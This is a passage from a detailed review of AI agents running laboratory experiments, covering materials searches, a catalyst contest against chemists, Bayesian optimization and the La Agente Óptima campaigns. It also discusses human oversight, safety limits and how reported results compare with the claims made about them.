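People also carried plates between some machines and moved scripts and data between computers that weren't on the same network. According to Brunnsåker and colleagues, the system needed no intellectual input from people beyond defining its scope and limitations. That is a large exception, since the scope included which facts went into the database and which kinds of experiment the laboratory could run. They also call the workflow "not fully automated". On a scale from King, the study's senior author, the system falls between Levels 2 and 3. It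 chose experiments and updated its hypotheses, as at Level 3, but people approved its plans and transferred its data, as at Level 2.

The paper evaluates nine hypotheses, the last of them using existing data. In three cases the yeast's resistance changed in the predicted direction, and a comparison with another compound suggested that the effect was specific. In three others it changed in the opposite direction, and in the remaining three there was no clear effect. The best-supported hypothesis was that the amino acid arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast. For each millimole of arginine per litre, yeast exposed to both grew 19% less than the separate effects would predict. The arginine hypothesis was also the only one of the three supported hypotheses for which the added compound built up inside the cells as predicted.

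One failed prediction led to a new experiment. The system had predicted that glutamate would make yeast less resistant to formic acid, but the yeast became more resistant. Software then ranked the molecules inside the treated cells by how strongly they were associated with growth, and the highest-ranked one in the laboratory's stock was aminoadipate. Brunnsåker and colleagues report as a new discovery that aminoadipate partly protected yeast from formic acid in a second experiment. This result needs some caution, because both substances are very toxic to yeast on their own. If one has already stopped most of the growth, the other can add little, and the combination can look less harmful than expected, a possibility the researchers mention.

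Keeping failures in a searchable record made a new experiment unnecessary for the ninth hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned the amino acid proline, which the system had already used as a comparison compound in the aminoadipate test. A database query found those results, and they contradicted the hypothesis.

The university announced the study on 30 September 2026 under the headline *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), which goes further than the paper. In the same article, King says people remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and ensuring ethical oversight.

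Two months earlier, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues had written that no system had yet made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment from start to finish. In several cases they discuss, groups of language-model agents proposed hypotheses that laboratories later confirmed, including that certain proteins would bind to the virus behind COVID-19, but people had chosen the problem and carried out the physical experiments in every case. The Chalmers system automated much more of the laboratory work but still falls short of their standard because of the safety approvals and manual transfers. King, by contrast, holds that the yeast robot Adam achieved autonomous discovery years ago. The disagreement may be about what counts as confirmation, because Adam's developers repeated some of its experiments by hand.

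At the A-Lab, human work is easiest to see when something breaks. Sisson describes how a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient can stop the robots in the middle of the night. If they can't restart by themselves, a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the fault remotely. A photo caption in Scientific American nonetheless says that the laboratory runs experiments at all hours with "no humans required". A student who gets several alerts a night, rather than one a month, is working a shift and not just serving as a backup.

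The A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round, while people set the direction, decide what to test and improve the machines. Early on, they had to attach a fake finger to one device so that the robots could press its start button. People also have to verify the results, as became obvious when the lab's 2023 paper on new materials needed a correction.

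In the protein study, people did much of their work between rounds. GPT-5 designed 480 plates of experiments over six months. Smith and colleagues report in their abstract that human intervention was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading supplies, but they describe more in the body of the paper. When GPT-5 wrote notes criticizing the variation between identical tests, people reformulated some stock solutions, and the typical variation fell from above 40% in early tests to 17%. They asked the model to rank its suggestions for new ingredients and bought those commercially available. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract used in every reaction. For the fourth, they gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and a rival group's paper describing the best result so far.

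The final mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 calculated from the rival group's paper. OpenAI credits the reduction to "an AI-driven autonomous lab" in its announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). But costs fell sharply in the fourth round, just after the human improvements and the new tools arrived, and Smith and colleagues attribute that drop to both together. The study therefore shows that people and GPT-5 reached a lower cost, but not how much of the saving came from the model's choices. Finding out would require giving the same improved materials to human experts or an ordinary optimization program and comparing the results.

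### Why shared facilities want a person in charge

Le Houx considers full autonomy a reasonable ambition for laboratories that own their equipment, but an unacceptable risk at national facilities that many groups share, for which he recommends Levels 3 and 4. A visiting group typically gets 48 to 96 hours with an instrument, which is too little time to train an agent on it, so the agent has to be trained on a simulation beforehand and work immediately. Visitors also bring very different samples and experiments, so an agent that has worked safely for one group may face conditions that are new to it when the next group arrives.

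At these facilities, an agent that moves a motor too far can cause a collision, destroy the equipment around a sample or interrupt the beam. Le Houx wants agents to pass tests on a simulated instrument before they can control a real one. During an experiment, a Level 3 agent would hand control back to a person whenever conditions went outside its approved range.

Responsibility is another reason for keeping a person in charge. Since an agent is less predictable than a script, some of the blame for anything it breaks may fall on whoever certified it. At Level 4, a person can veto large changes of plan and keeps final authority.

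An agent that searches for surprising data may pick out readings from a faulty detector, since a fault can produce very surprising data. Le Houx would make the agent check the instrument's calibration before treating an anomaly as a discovery. For experiments on poorly understood kinds of failure, he would also require a person to validate the agent's findings.

He argues that facilities would lose little by stopping short of Level 5. His example is a battery material that fails at tiny surface notches. An ordinary scan uses more than 99% of the beam on parts of the material where nothing important happens, and he estimates that a Level 3 system aimed at the notches could be about ten times as efficient. The estimate is theoretical and covers only one material, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

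His rules for liability also need work because they can conflict. One makes the facility responsible whenever its safety hardware fails to block a dangerous command. Another makes the visiting user responsible if the simulation predicted the damage and the agent went ahead. If the simulation predicts a collision, the agent goes ahead, and the hardware fails to prevent it, the facility is responsible under the first rule and the user under the second.

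## Do agents find better candidates than fixed pipelines or human experts?

Agents do not reliably find better candidates than fixed pipelines or human experts. In simulated searches for new alloys, an agent did about as well as the best fixed pipeline. In a laboratory contest over a catalyst, four chemists beat an agent in both of its runs, although they spent about 35 times as long on the reasoning. Language models have beaten Bayesian optimization in some tests and lost to it in others.

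### Against fixed pipelines

Malik and colleagues compared their methods on 30 sets of metals, ten with three elements, ten with four and ten with five. Every method searched every set five times, with 50 tests per search. Stable compounds are much easier to find in some sets than in others, so the researchers scored each method against a baseline that picks random compositions and random atom positions.

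They used two ratios. The acceleration factor compares how many tests, t, the baseline and the method need to find the same number k of new stable materials:

AF(k) = t_baseline(k) / t_method(k)

The enhancement factor compares how many materials, D, the two have found after the same number of tests:

EF(t) = D_method(t) / D_baseline(t)

If the baseline finds its fifth stable material on test 40 and a method finds its fifth on test 8, the method's acceleration factor is 5. If the baseline has found 6 materials after 50 tests and the method has found 18, the method's enhancement factor is 3.

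These are the averages over all 30 sets, with standard errors for the two ratios:

| Method | Acceleration factor | Enhancement factor | Share of tests that found a new stable material | Types of crystal symmetry found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random structures, random compositions (baseline) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 1.0 |
| Random structures, language model picks compositions | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 12% | 1.0 |
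| Generative model, random compositions | 1.7 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 0.1 | 19% | 2.7 |
| Generative model, written rule picks compositions | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 21% | 3.7 |
| Generative model, language model picks compositions | 3.9 ± 0.4 | 3.3 ± 0.2 | 26% | 6.8 |
| Generative model, surrogate ranks the structures | 6.4 ± 0.5 | 5.3 ± 0.4 | 39% | 3.3 |
| Agent | 5.4 ± 0.5 | 6.0 ± 0.4 | 40% | 10.4 |

The surrogate pipeline was faster, while the agent made more finds. Malik and colleagues call the agent's enhancement factor significantly better, but both gaps are less than one and a half times the combined standard error, and the shares of successful tests are almost identical. The two methods look tied on these averages, though a comparison matched set by set might show a difference.

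The ratios also make both methods look better than a simple count would. The agent found about 20 stable materials per search and the baseline about 6, a ratio of 3.3, whereas the average of the ratios is 6.0. The likely reason is that averaging ratios gives heavy weight to sets where the baseline finds almost nothing. This would also explain how a language model choosing compositions for random structures could score 1.5 while finding hardly any more materials overall. In a few of the five-element sets the baseline found nothing, and Malik and colleagues assigned those sets an acceleration factor of 50. One such set among 30 would raise an average of 5 by about 1.5, which is more than the gap between the pipeline and the agent.

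The agent and the surrogate pipeline found similar numbers of materials, but the materials were quite different. In a typical search, the pipeline's finds covered about 19 compositions but only about three types of crystal symmetry, while the agent's covered about 11 compositions and ten types of symmetry. So the pipeline usually found one structure per composition, while the agent often went back to a good composition and found other ways to arrange the same atoms. A chemist who wants leads in as many alloys as possible would prefer the pipeline's list.

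It is hard to tell how much the agent gained from choosing its own steps, because it could use both the surrogate and its own judgement about compositions, while each fixed pipeline in the main comparison had only the surrogate or only a language model. A fairer baseline would be a pipeline in which GPT 5.1 picks the composition and the surrogate then picks the structure.

The agent's training data may also have included some of the answers. Malik and colleagues recommend training every part of a method only on the materials known at the start of the search, so that no method can score by recalling materials outside that set. Researchers cannot do this with a commercial language model that has already been trained on much of the literature.

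Choosing compositions well mattered more as the number of elements grew, because each added element multiplies the possible compositions and makes stable ones sparser. In the larger sets, a language model choosing compositions for randomly placed atoms did better than the trained generative model with random compositions. Malik and colleagues saw similar trends in oxides, halides and chalcogenides, which include many battery and solar-cell materials.

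The surrogate pipeline did worse when Malik and colleagues, in a second set of runs, lowered the stability limit from 0.1 to 0.01 electronvolts per atom above the convex hull. If the surrogate's estimates were typically off by 0.03, they could distinguish a compound at 0.02 from one at 0.2, which is enough for the default limit, but not one at 0.005 from one at 0.02. Under the stricter limit, only the compound at 0.005 counts as stable. Methods that planned which compositions to try kept most of their advantage over the baseline.

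All these scores come from a neural network oracle. If the surrogate and the oracle both overrate the same kind of structure, the pipeline selects it and the oracle scores it as a success. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their generators and energy models rely on data from the Materials Project, which may make the searches easier than real ones. Shared errors would probably help the surrogate pipeline most, because it uses the surrogate for every selection. Using slower simulations or laboratory tests as the oracle, which Malik and colleagues name as a next step, could therefore change the ranking.

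### Against a team of chemists

*Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, by Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, compared an agent with people in a laboratory at the University of Liverpool. The goal was to find a mixture that produces as much hydrogen as possible under light. The 25 possible ingredients included four kinds of light-absorbing organic particle, 12 inorganic powders, a platinum salt, ascorbic acid and several detergents. A mobile robot carried the samples, 16 at a time, between machines that prepared, lit and measured them.

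An agent based on GPT-5.1 chose the first 23 batches. Starting from those results, a human team of four of the study's authors, who had read the agent's logs, chose ten more batches (160 experiments). The agent also chose ten more from the same starting point in each of two separate runs with different instructions. The comparison therefore tested who could best improve on an agent's work, not how well people would have done from scratch.

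The researchers then tested the best mixture from each search 15 more times:

| Search | Average hydrogen production (micromoles per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 126 | 8 |
| Agent, first run | 117 | 17 |
| Agent, second run | 103 | 15 |

In a separate set of five tests, the best mixture from the agent's first 20 batches produced 93. By that measure, the human team improved on the starting point by about 35%, and the agent's two runs improved on it by 26% and 11%. The team clearly beat the second run. Its lead over the first was about 1.9 standard errors, so chance could explain it, although the human mixture was more consistent from one test to the next. One human team and two agent runs are weak evidence of how another team or a third run would do.

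The chemists won largely by testing an obvious extension of the agent's own finding. The agent had discovered that a detergent called SDS greatly improved mixtures containing one of the four organic particles, and then kept working on that particle. The first hypothesis on the human team's list was that SDS might also help the other three, and one of those three became the basis of the winning mixture. The team tested ten hypotheses in its first six batches, mostly in triplicate, and spent the last four batches refining what had worked.

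Yeow and colleagues also measured how unlikely the agent was to take that route. They restarted it 20 times from the point where the search split and collected 320 proposed mixtures. Of these, 194 had the same four active ingredients as the leading mixture, and only two had the combination that won for the human team. In the contest, the team tried 88 different mixtures in its 160 experiments, while the agent tried 75 and 64. The agent repeated some mixtures because it had been instructed to check for noise, a reasonable precaution that used up part of the budget.

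The agent also made mistakes that triggered no warning. Yeow and colleagues list eight main ones, which they found by reading its logs. At the start, it treated the platinum salt as pure platinum, although platinum makes up only about 40% of the salt's mass, so its figures for platinum content were wrong throughout. Most of the restarted runs that attempted the calculation made the same error, so it was not a chance mistake. It may also have harmed the results, because the mixtures that the human team shortlisted at the end contained at least twice as much platinum as the best one at the split.

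In batch 13, the agent submitted the same 16 mixtures as in batch 12. In batch 15, it described the results around its best mixture as a flat plateau, although halving the SDS had cut hydrogen production almost in half. It identified this drop only four batches later. In batch 29, it returned to a recipe from an earlier stage of the project, when the samples had spent longer under the light, and did not account for the finding that more platinum worked better under the new conditions. That error affected every remaining batch. The researchers reran the last four batches with a new prompt, and the agent made the same mistake twice more. The original run and the rerun ended with the same best mixture.

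The second run produced the weakest catalyst of the three, even though people watched it more closely and restarted the agent's analysis in four batches where it had failed. Restarting a failed analysis lets the search continue but does not broaden it.

Some of the agent's disadvantages came from limits on its data and ingredients rather than from its reasoning. During the first 20 batches, strong samples overloaded the hydrogen detector. The raw data showed this as a split peak, but the agent received only the area of each peak, so it could not have detected the problem. It also did not know that some mixtures changed visibly when SDS was added. That observation led the chemists to try two related detergents that were not among the 25 ingredients, and both worked at least as well. Like the robot scientist Adam, the agent could not consider an explanation or an ingredient that people had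 left out of its search.

### Against Bayesian optimization

The model or the human team chose all 912 experiments in the catalyst project, so the results don't show how Bayesian optimization would have done. Several of the same researchers made that comparison in another study, *Can We Automate Scientific Reasoning in Closed-Loop Experiments using Large Language Models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). They tested BORA, a hybrid that combines a language model's hypotheses with Bayesian optimization. The benchmarks were a ten-variable hydrogen-production experiment and a seven-variable simulation of pétanque, a game in which players throw metal balls at a target.

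The hybrids did better than Bayesian optimization alone, mainly at the start. Ordinary Bayesian optimization begins with little or no data and has to use tests to find out which regions are hopeless, while a language model can often rule some of them out from general knowledge. Cissé and colleagues also prove that BORA converges to Bayesian optimization given enough experiments, so any benefit from the language model has to come early. The hybrid is therefore most useful to a laboratory that can run only a few experiments.

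Language models without Bayesian optimization matched or beat the hybrid in some settings. Cissé and colleagues got their strongest result of this kind when the model chose one experiment at a time, probably because it got feedback more often. Over 150 experiments, a model can adjust its choices in response to results 149 times if it picks experiments one by one, but only 14 times if it picks them in batches of ten. Picking one by one also means that a wrong hypothesis wastes one experiment instead of ten.

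Batch size might explain part of the difference between the two studies described above. Malik and colleagues' agent saw every result before choosing its next alloy. The catalyst agent had to choose 16 mixtures at a time, and it made only ten decisions in each run after the split. The human team worked under the same limit but used its batches to test several unrelated hypotheses in parallel, an approach that suits large batches. The agent might have done better choosing one experiment at a time, but that would have slowed down a robot built to handle 16 samples at once.

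In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu found that classical methods consistently did better than open-source language models on problems in genetics and molecular chemistry. The agents did equally well when the researchers shuffled the results they received, so they were evidently choosing from prior knowledge. Müller and colleagues, who built La Agente Óptima to supervise Bayesian optimization, conclude from this and other work that language models and Bayesian optimization are complementary. They cite a system by Brunzema and colleagues in which an agent could reconfigure a Bayesian optimizer during the run. On reaction-optimization benchmarks, the combination did better than either a language model or standard Bayesian optimization alone, but every test in that study used a mathematical function instead of real chemistry.

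### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree partly because prior knowledge helps more in some searches than in others. Müller and colleagues write that language models choose well between named options, such as solvents or catalysts, in chemistry that the literature covers well. They expect methods that learn mostly from new data to work better where the literature is thin.

The catalyst project shows how much an agent's proposals can depend on which papers it reads. Yeow and colleagues gave the agent ten files of background material, including a key study of the organic particles. When they removed the files and restarted the agent 20 times, it found that study in only a quarter of the runs. In half, it found a different paper reporting that SDS was strongly harmful in a similar system. SDS turned out to be one of the most useful ingredients, but only four of the 20 runs proposed any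 mixture with it, compared with 14 when the agent had the files.

Even with the files, the agent included the combination of ingredients it later settled on in only two of its 320 opening proposals. It learned to favor that combination from experiments, and then favored it too heavily.

A larger search space can favour a language model or work against it. In Malik and colleagues' simulations, planning was more valuable in larger spaces. *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Caldas Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026) used language models such as GPT-4o as the surrogate, which predicted results and their uncertainty from written descriptions of past experiments. The search came close to the highest yield that chemical equilibrium allows after six rounds in a pool of 3,700 candidates, and after ten rounds in a pool of 360,000. The larger pool took only four more rounds,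 but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. The agent in the catalyst project also had a large space to search, but it stayed in one corner. Size is less of a problem when general knowledge can rule out most of the space, and more of a problem when an early success keeps the search in one area.

The quality of the surrogate matters at least as much. In the alloy searches, ranking structures with a surrogate raised a simple pipeline's acceleration factor from 1.7 to 6.4, which left an agent little room to do better. No comparable surrogate existed for the hydrogen mixtures. When a field has an accurate surrogate that takes little compute, a fixed pipeline is hard to beat and easier to check. If the surrogate is poor, or its errors are about as large as the differences that matter, something else has to guide the choice of what to test, and a language model or a chemist becomes more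 valuable.

Newer language models might change the results. The main alloy comparison and the catalyst contest both used GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, and Gupta and colleagues used weaker open-source models. Claude Opus 5 did well in the colour-matching test by Qin and colleagues, where it could not have relied on chemical knowledge alone. But newer models are not always better at this task. In tests of five models by Cissé and colleagues, o3 gave the strongest results, ahead of the more recent GPT-5.

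Some of the agent's failures may be fixable without a better model. Yeow and colleagues blame five of its eight main errors at least partly on a data-analysis tool that failed to run properly. In some of these cases, the project's history had also grown too long for the model to take in at once. A scaffold that stopped after a failed analysis, or that rejected a batch identical to the previous one, would have caught at least some of these errors.

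The last difference is whether the comparison includes human time. The human team logged 34.65 person-hours between 23 March and 10 April 2026, or about 13 minutes of thought per experiment. Müller and colleagues estimate that the agent spent about one hour reasoning and ran experiments at twice the team's rate. With that hour of reasoning, the agent's better run reached 93% of the human result.

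Neither figure includes everything. People also assembled the agent's background files, wrote its instructions, noticed that the detector was overloaded and restarted its failed analyses. After the split, the agent used 384 experiments, counting the four batches that the researchers ran twice, while the human team used 160. If experiments are the expensive part, as Malik and colleagues assume, the human team was both cheaper and better. But for a laboratory whose robots stand idle until four people find time to meet, an agent that in an hour achieves most of what the team did may be worth more.

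## What happens when an agent runs real experiments with a person on call?

An agent can keep a real search going for days, but the person on call does much more than answer alarms. Möller and colleagues give an unusually full record of this in their work on La Agente Óptima, a system in which an agent sets up and supervises Bayesian optimization. In September 2026 they reported two campaigns on laboratory equipment. In one, the agent tried to give droplets of liquid a particular shape and missed its target. In the other, it nearly doubled the yield of a chemical reaction. In both, it depended on people for facts about the equipment that it could not observe.

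### A program for the routine, an agent for the rest

Óptima divides the work between two agents and two ordinary programs. A coordinating agent talks to the operator and interprets the results. A specialist agent writes a Python program for the campaign, tests it and writes instructions for running it. An optimization service stores the results and calculates which candidate to test next.

Once the campaign starts, the Python program runs in a loop without calling a language model. It gets a candidate from the optimization service, sends it to the robot, waits for the measurement and returns the result. A monitor filters the program's output and wakes the coordinating agent for events such as a finished experiment or a failure. The agent can then explain the result to the operator, have the program repaired, recommend a change of plan or propose an experiment itself.

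In effect, the agent writes a fixed pipeline and then supervises it. If it rewrites the pipeline partway through, any earlier review is out of date.

Möller and colleagues tested this arrangement on two problems with known answers, running each version three times per problem with 60 tests per run. One problem was an artificial function with many false peaks, scored from 0 to 1. An agent that called the optimization service itself in every round averaged 0.32. An agent that wrote a program to make those calls averaged 0.56, and the full system, with a specialist to write the program, averaged 0.77. The other problem was to find a reaction with a yield of at least 90% in a table of 1,728 measured reactions. All three versions succeeded in every run, with the first agent taking 45 tests on average, the second 38 and the full system 25.

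The case for using a program is fairly good, since it helped on both problems even without a specialist. Adding the specialist is harder to justify. It doubled the cost to $1.61 per run, and on the reactions the version without it made slightly better progress on average over the 60 tests, although that version took longer to reach 90%.

### A droplet at 65°

The first campaign used RAISE, a robot that Gu and co-workers built to mix liquids, place droplets on a surface and photograph them. Image-processing software then measures the contact angle, at which the edge of a droplet meets the surface. The higher the angle, the more the droplet beads up instead of spreading out. This behavior matters for coatings, textiles and biomedical devices.

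The operator asked for a mixture of water, ethanol and a detergent with a contact angle within one degree of 65°. The agent had to choose two starting mixtures from the literature and then proceed in small steps, each with the operator's approval. The starting mixtures measured 71.4° and 72.7°, and two rounds of optimization brought the best result down to 70.3°. The operator approved ten more rounds.

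In one of these, the optimizer suggested a mixture with 60% ethanol. RAISE could not make it because the available stock solutions limited ethanol to about 50%, and the operator's instructions had left out this limit. The specialist agent had written the program to record any failed test as a contact angle of 180°, the highest possible value, so the optimizer received 180° as if RAISE had measured it.

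That one number made the optimizer avoid mixtures with a lot of ethanol. Its surrogate model predicts similar angles for similar mixtures, and 180° is 115° from the target, while the best real result was about 5° away. The next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol, and none improved on 70.3°. The best mixtures later turned out to contain between 32% and 50% ethanol.

The operator then told the agent about the ethanol limit. With the operator's approval, the agent started a new campaign with the correct limit and the 13 real measurements, leaving out the false one. The search moved to mixtures with more ethanol and soon reached 68.6°. But the program still recorded failures as 180°, and two more tests failed, this time on mixtures that RAISE could make. Both contained 30–36% ethanol, close to the best result so far, so the false values steered the optimizer away from the most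 promising region.

When the operator asked for a review, the agent identified the 180° values as the problem. It pointed out that a failed measurement is missing data, not a bad result. It proposed a third campaign that would start from all 18 real measurements, repeat a failed test up to twice, and record no angle if the test kept failing. The operator approved, and five more rounds brought the angle to 68.1°. With time running out, the operator allowed one last experiment. The agent chose the mixture itself, using the maximum amount of ethanol, and the resulting angle was 67.8°.

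| Stage | What people and the agent contributed | Tests | Best angle so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mixtures | The agent chose them from the literature | 2 | 71.4° |
| Original campaign | The operator approved each block of tests | 12 | 70.3° |
| Corrected limit | The operator supplied the ethanol limit | 7 | 68.6° |
| False values removed | The agent proposed the correction and the operator approved it | 5 | 68.1° |
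| Last experiment | The operator allowed one test and the agent chose it | 1 | 67.8° |

Óptima corrected only the way the program recorded failures, though Möller and colleagues write in their abstract that it "identified and corrected a mid-run measurement failure". A person found the physical cause, a slight shift of the backlight relative to the droplet that made it hard for the software to find the droplet's outline. Nobody told the agent this during the campaign, and it had no camera images to work it out from. The third campaign had no failed measurements, so the new rule for repeating tests was never used. If the light had caused more failures, repeated tests could have failed in the same way.

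The correction was right, but it is hard to show that it improved the result. The largest gain came after the operator supplied the ethanol limit. After the false values were gone, the best angle fell by only another 0.5°. RAISE's three measurements of one mixture ranged from 71.4° to 73.6°, a spread of 2.2°, so the 0.5° drop could easily be noise. Those repeated measurements were in the record, but the agent did not use them in its analysis.

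The agent concluded from the last result that these ingredients probably could not reach 65°. It advised repeating the measurement and, if the result held, changing the ingredients. Möller and colleagues call the agent's conclusion correct, but it rests on a single test at the edge of the permitted range. The campaign took 2 hours and 38 minutes, and the operator sent 11 messages, about one every 14 minutes, which is closer to working alongside the agent than to being on call.

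A made-up score for a failed candidate is not always harmful. In a computational campaign on porous crystals, Óptima's program gave a score of zero to combinations of building blocks that could not fit together. Only one of the first nine combinations was possible, but 14 of the next 21 were, because the optimizer had learned from the zeros which crystals the software could build. In contrast, a result of 180° for a droplet that the camera failed to measure contained no real information.

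### Five days of flow chemistry

The longer campaign ran on RoboChem-Flex, which Pilon, Slattery and colleagues (2026) describe as a low-cost, modular self-driving laboratory. It sends small portions of a reaction mixture through a tube under a lamp and measures how much product has formed. Möller and colleagues had Óptima optimize a reaction that researchers had already studied on the platform.

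The search covered seven settings. The agent chose six varied experiments to start with, and the optimizer chose the next 14. The operator had asked for a high yield and, as a secondary goal, greener conditions, so the agent devised a score that rewarded using less material and light. After 20 experiments, the operator told the agent to pursue yield alone. The agent set up a new campaign that kept the earlier results, and three more experiments brought the total to 23.

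The best yield rose from 30.0% in the starting experiments to 48.5% under the combined goal. The first experiment after the goal changed gave 58.8%, the highest yield of the campaign. That figure comes from one measurement, and nobody repeated the experiment.

The campaign lasted five days and eight hours, including nights when the robot worked unattended and a pause of almost two days to prepare the hardware. The operator sent 69 messages. Möller and colleagues describe the operator's role as "high-level oversight and necessary physical interventions", but the conversation they published includes several detailed technical decisions by the operator.

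One came in the first run, when the measuring instrument rejected a setting and the agent changed it. The operator realized that the program was requesting the wrong type of measurement and that the original setting would work with the right type. The agent had earlier suggested checking the measurement type but had not connected it with the error. The program also queued a second run with the same fault before the agent could stop it.

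On another occasion the operator overruled the agent and got a better result. An experiment had failed the platform's quality check twice because the signal from the product was too broad to be reliable. The readings were 27% and 26%, and the agent recommended giving up on the experiment. The operator asked for one more try, which passed the check with a yield of 45.1%, at that point the second-highest of the campaign. The experiment that yielded 48.5% had also failed at first, with a reading of 25%. The same conditions could produce very different readings, so there is reason to be cautious about any yield measured only once.

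The most serious problem came after the 58.8% result. One run failed during analysis, and the next five gave yields of 54.5%, 0%, 0%, 45.8% and 0%. The program accepted all five and passed them to the optimizer. The agent had set the program to stop after five zeros in a row, which is a sensible rule for detecting a broken instrument, but the rule did not cover zeros mixed with good results. After another run failed, a technician prepared the robot again and said that everything since the trouble began should be discarded. The operator relayed this to the agent, which rebuilt the campaign without those results.

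As with the droplets, an unreliable number had entered the search as an ordinary result, and a person in the laboratory had to point out the problem. The agent could investigate such results when it had the raw data. The campaign's first experiment had also given a yield of zero, and the operator asked the agent to look into it. The agent downloaded the instrument's full record, confirmed that the right type of measurement had run, and found no clear sign of the product, which supported the conclusion that the yield really was zero.

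### The cost against a human-directed campaign

Möller and colleagues compared these 23 experiments with 50 from an earlier campaign on the same reaction and equipment. That campaign also used Bayesian optimization, but a person set it up, supervised it and decided when to stop. The comparison is therefore between an agent and a person, each in charge of similar software, and not between an agent's choice of experiments and a chemist's.

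| | Human-directed campaign | Óptima |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments counted | 50 | 23 |
| Best yield | 70.9% | 58.8% |
| Best yield after about €98 of chemicals and solvent | 63.9% | 58.8% |
| Experiments with no yield | 27 | 2 |
| Chemicals and solvent | €230 | €98 |
| Language models | none | €101 |
| Total, including electricity | €233 | €203 |

Óptima used 39% as much starting material as the human-directed campaign and cost 13% less in total, but it reached a lower yield. The human-directed campaign was already ahead after 18 experiments, when it had spent about as much on chemicals and solvent as Óptima did in total. The human-directed campaign's 63.9% yield came from its starting experiments rather than the optimizer, so luck or a good initial design may explain the lead.

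Óptima's best conditions used reagents more efficiently than the human-directed campaign's best conditions. Excluding solvent, the product weighed 19.6% as much as the ingredients, compared with 15.3% for the human-directed conditions. With the reaction solvent included, however, Óptima's conditions needed more material, at 56 kilograms per kilogram of product compared with 49.

The cost saving is also doubtful, because the totals for Óptima include only the chemicals and solvent for the 23 experiments in the final record. The published conversation describes at least nine other runs that reached the measurement stage and so must have used chemicals and solvent too. At the average of €4.26 per run, they would have cost about €38, more than the €30 saving. Three of them gave zero yields, so the number of failed experiments in the table is low partly because the researchers left these runs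 out. The human-directed campaign may have had uncounted runs as well.

Neither total includes the operator's time, which nobody measured. If one campaign needed much more attention than the other, wages could easily outweigh a €30 difference. Language-model costs could change the comparison too, since they made up half of Óptima's bill and depend on the model and its price at the time.

Möller and colleagues acknowledge that one pair of campaigns cannot show which approach searches better, particularly since the two differed in search space, starting experiments and length. Their two physical campaigns do show that an agent can set up a search on two very different machines, keep it going through faults, and change its goal or limits without losing earlier results. Two campaigns are too few to estimate how often the agent would miss a fault.

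They also can't establish Möller and colleagues' claim that Óptima makes such work accessible to scientists without specialist help. Developers of both robots co-wrote the paper, and the operator of the flow campaign knew enough to spot the wrong type of measurement. A better test would be to give the system to laboratories that didn't help build it, run several campaigns in each, and record every run and every hour of human work.

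### Limits the agent cannot lift

On RoboChem-Flex, the agent could control the pumps and lamp only by sending requests through RoBridge, a program on the robot's computer that enforces fixed rules and that the agent could not change.

RoBridge checks each request against the equipment's current settings. For example, the operator's files allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the lamp array had only five levels. RoBridge published the permitted levels, and the agent planned the campaign around them. If a request breaks a rule, RoBridge rejects it and returns an explanation that the agent can use to correct the request. These checks did not catch the wrong type of measurement in the first run, because each type was valid on its own and the error was in the combination of settings.

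It also allows only one active campaign at a time, so two agents, or an agent and a person, cannot give the robot conflicting work. Within a campaign, experiments wait in a queue. After many types of temporary fault, the program automatically restarts the platform, but if the same fault occurs twice in a row, it stops until a person intervenes.

The strictest rule is that no chemistry can start until a technician has signed off on the physical layout. A remote agent can't tell whether somebody has prepared a solution or put the right vial in the right place, so it can only propose a layout. A technician then compares the proposal with what is in the machine, corrects it and signs it with a name and PIN. This has to be done at the robot's own computer because the form can't be accessed over the network. The signature confirms the layout at the time of the check, but it can't guarantee that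 the equipment will still give reliable results several days later.

RoBridge also records every change to the robot's state, and the person or program responsible, in a log that reveals later editing. Óptima's optimization service keeps a separate log that is less strict, because by default an action goes ahead even if the service fails to record it. The service was unavailable at one point during the flow campaign and lost a submitted score, which the researchers later recalculated.

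A newer agent from the same research group has similar limits and does more to recognize failed experiments. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that operates a chemical-analysis instrument within limits set by people and needs authorization for any action that changes the state of the equipment. The agent ranked a set of reagents and flagged failed experiments, and chemists confirmed those judgements about the failures. An ordinary script produced the same ranking, so in that test the agent was more useful for explaining the data and catching failures than for choosing the best reagent.

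## Do agents change course when results contradict them?

Agents often stick to a wrong idea after their own results have contradicted it. In a large study from April 2026, agents revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in 26% of the runs analysed, though some of the other runs may have given them no reason to. In a later test that included some newer models, the models could nearly always tell which of two explanations a result supported when told what each one predicted, but they were much worse at working out the predictions themselves.

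### What agents did with their evidence

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. Four areas involved workflows, in which the agent follows a known series of steps to simulate molecules, build model surfaces for catalysis, train a program to predict a material's energy, or operate an atomic force microscope. Three required the agent to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra (the kind of problem DENDRAL was built to solve), identify the metal ions in a solution, or work out the wiring of a hidden resistor network. The eighth area, planning how to make a molecule from chemicals that can be bought, lay between the two groups.

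The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds. One, ReAct, makes the model write out its reasoning before each tool request. The other uses the tool-calling format built into the model's interface and does not ask for reasoning.

The researchers studied the agents' reasoning in about 620 ReAct traces, the written records of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled passages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer, then linked them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, or from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. A hypothesis with no link to a test counted as an untested claim, and evidence with no link leading from it counted as ignored.

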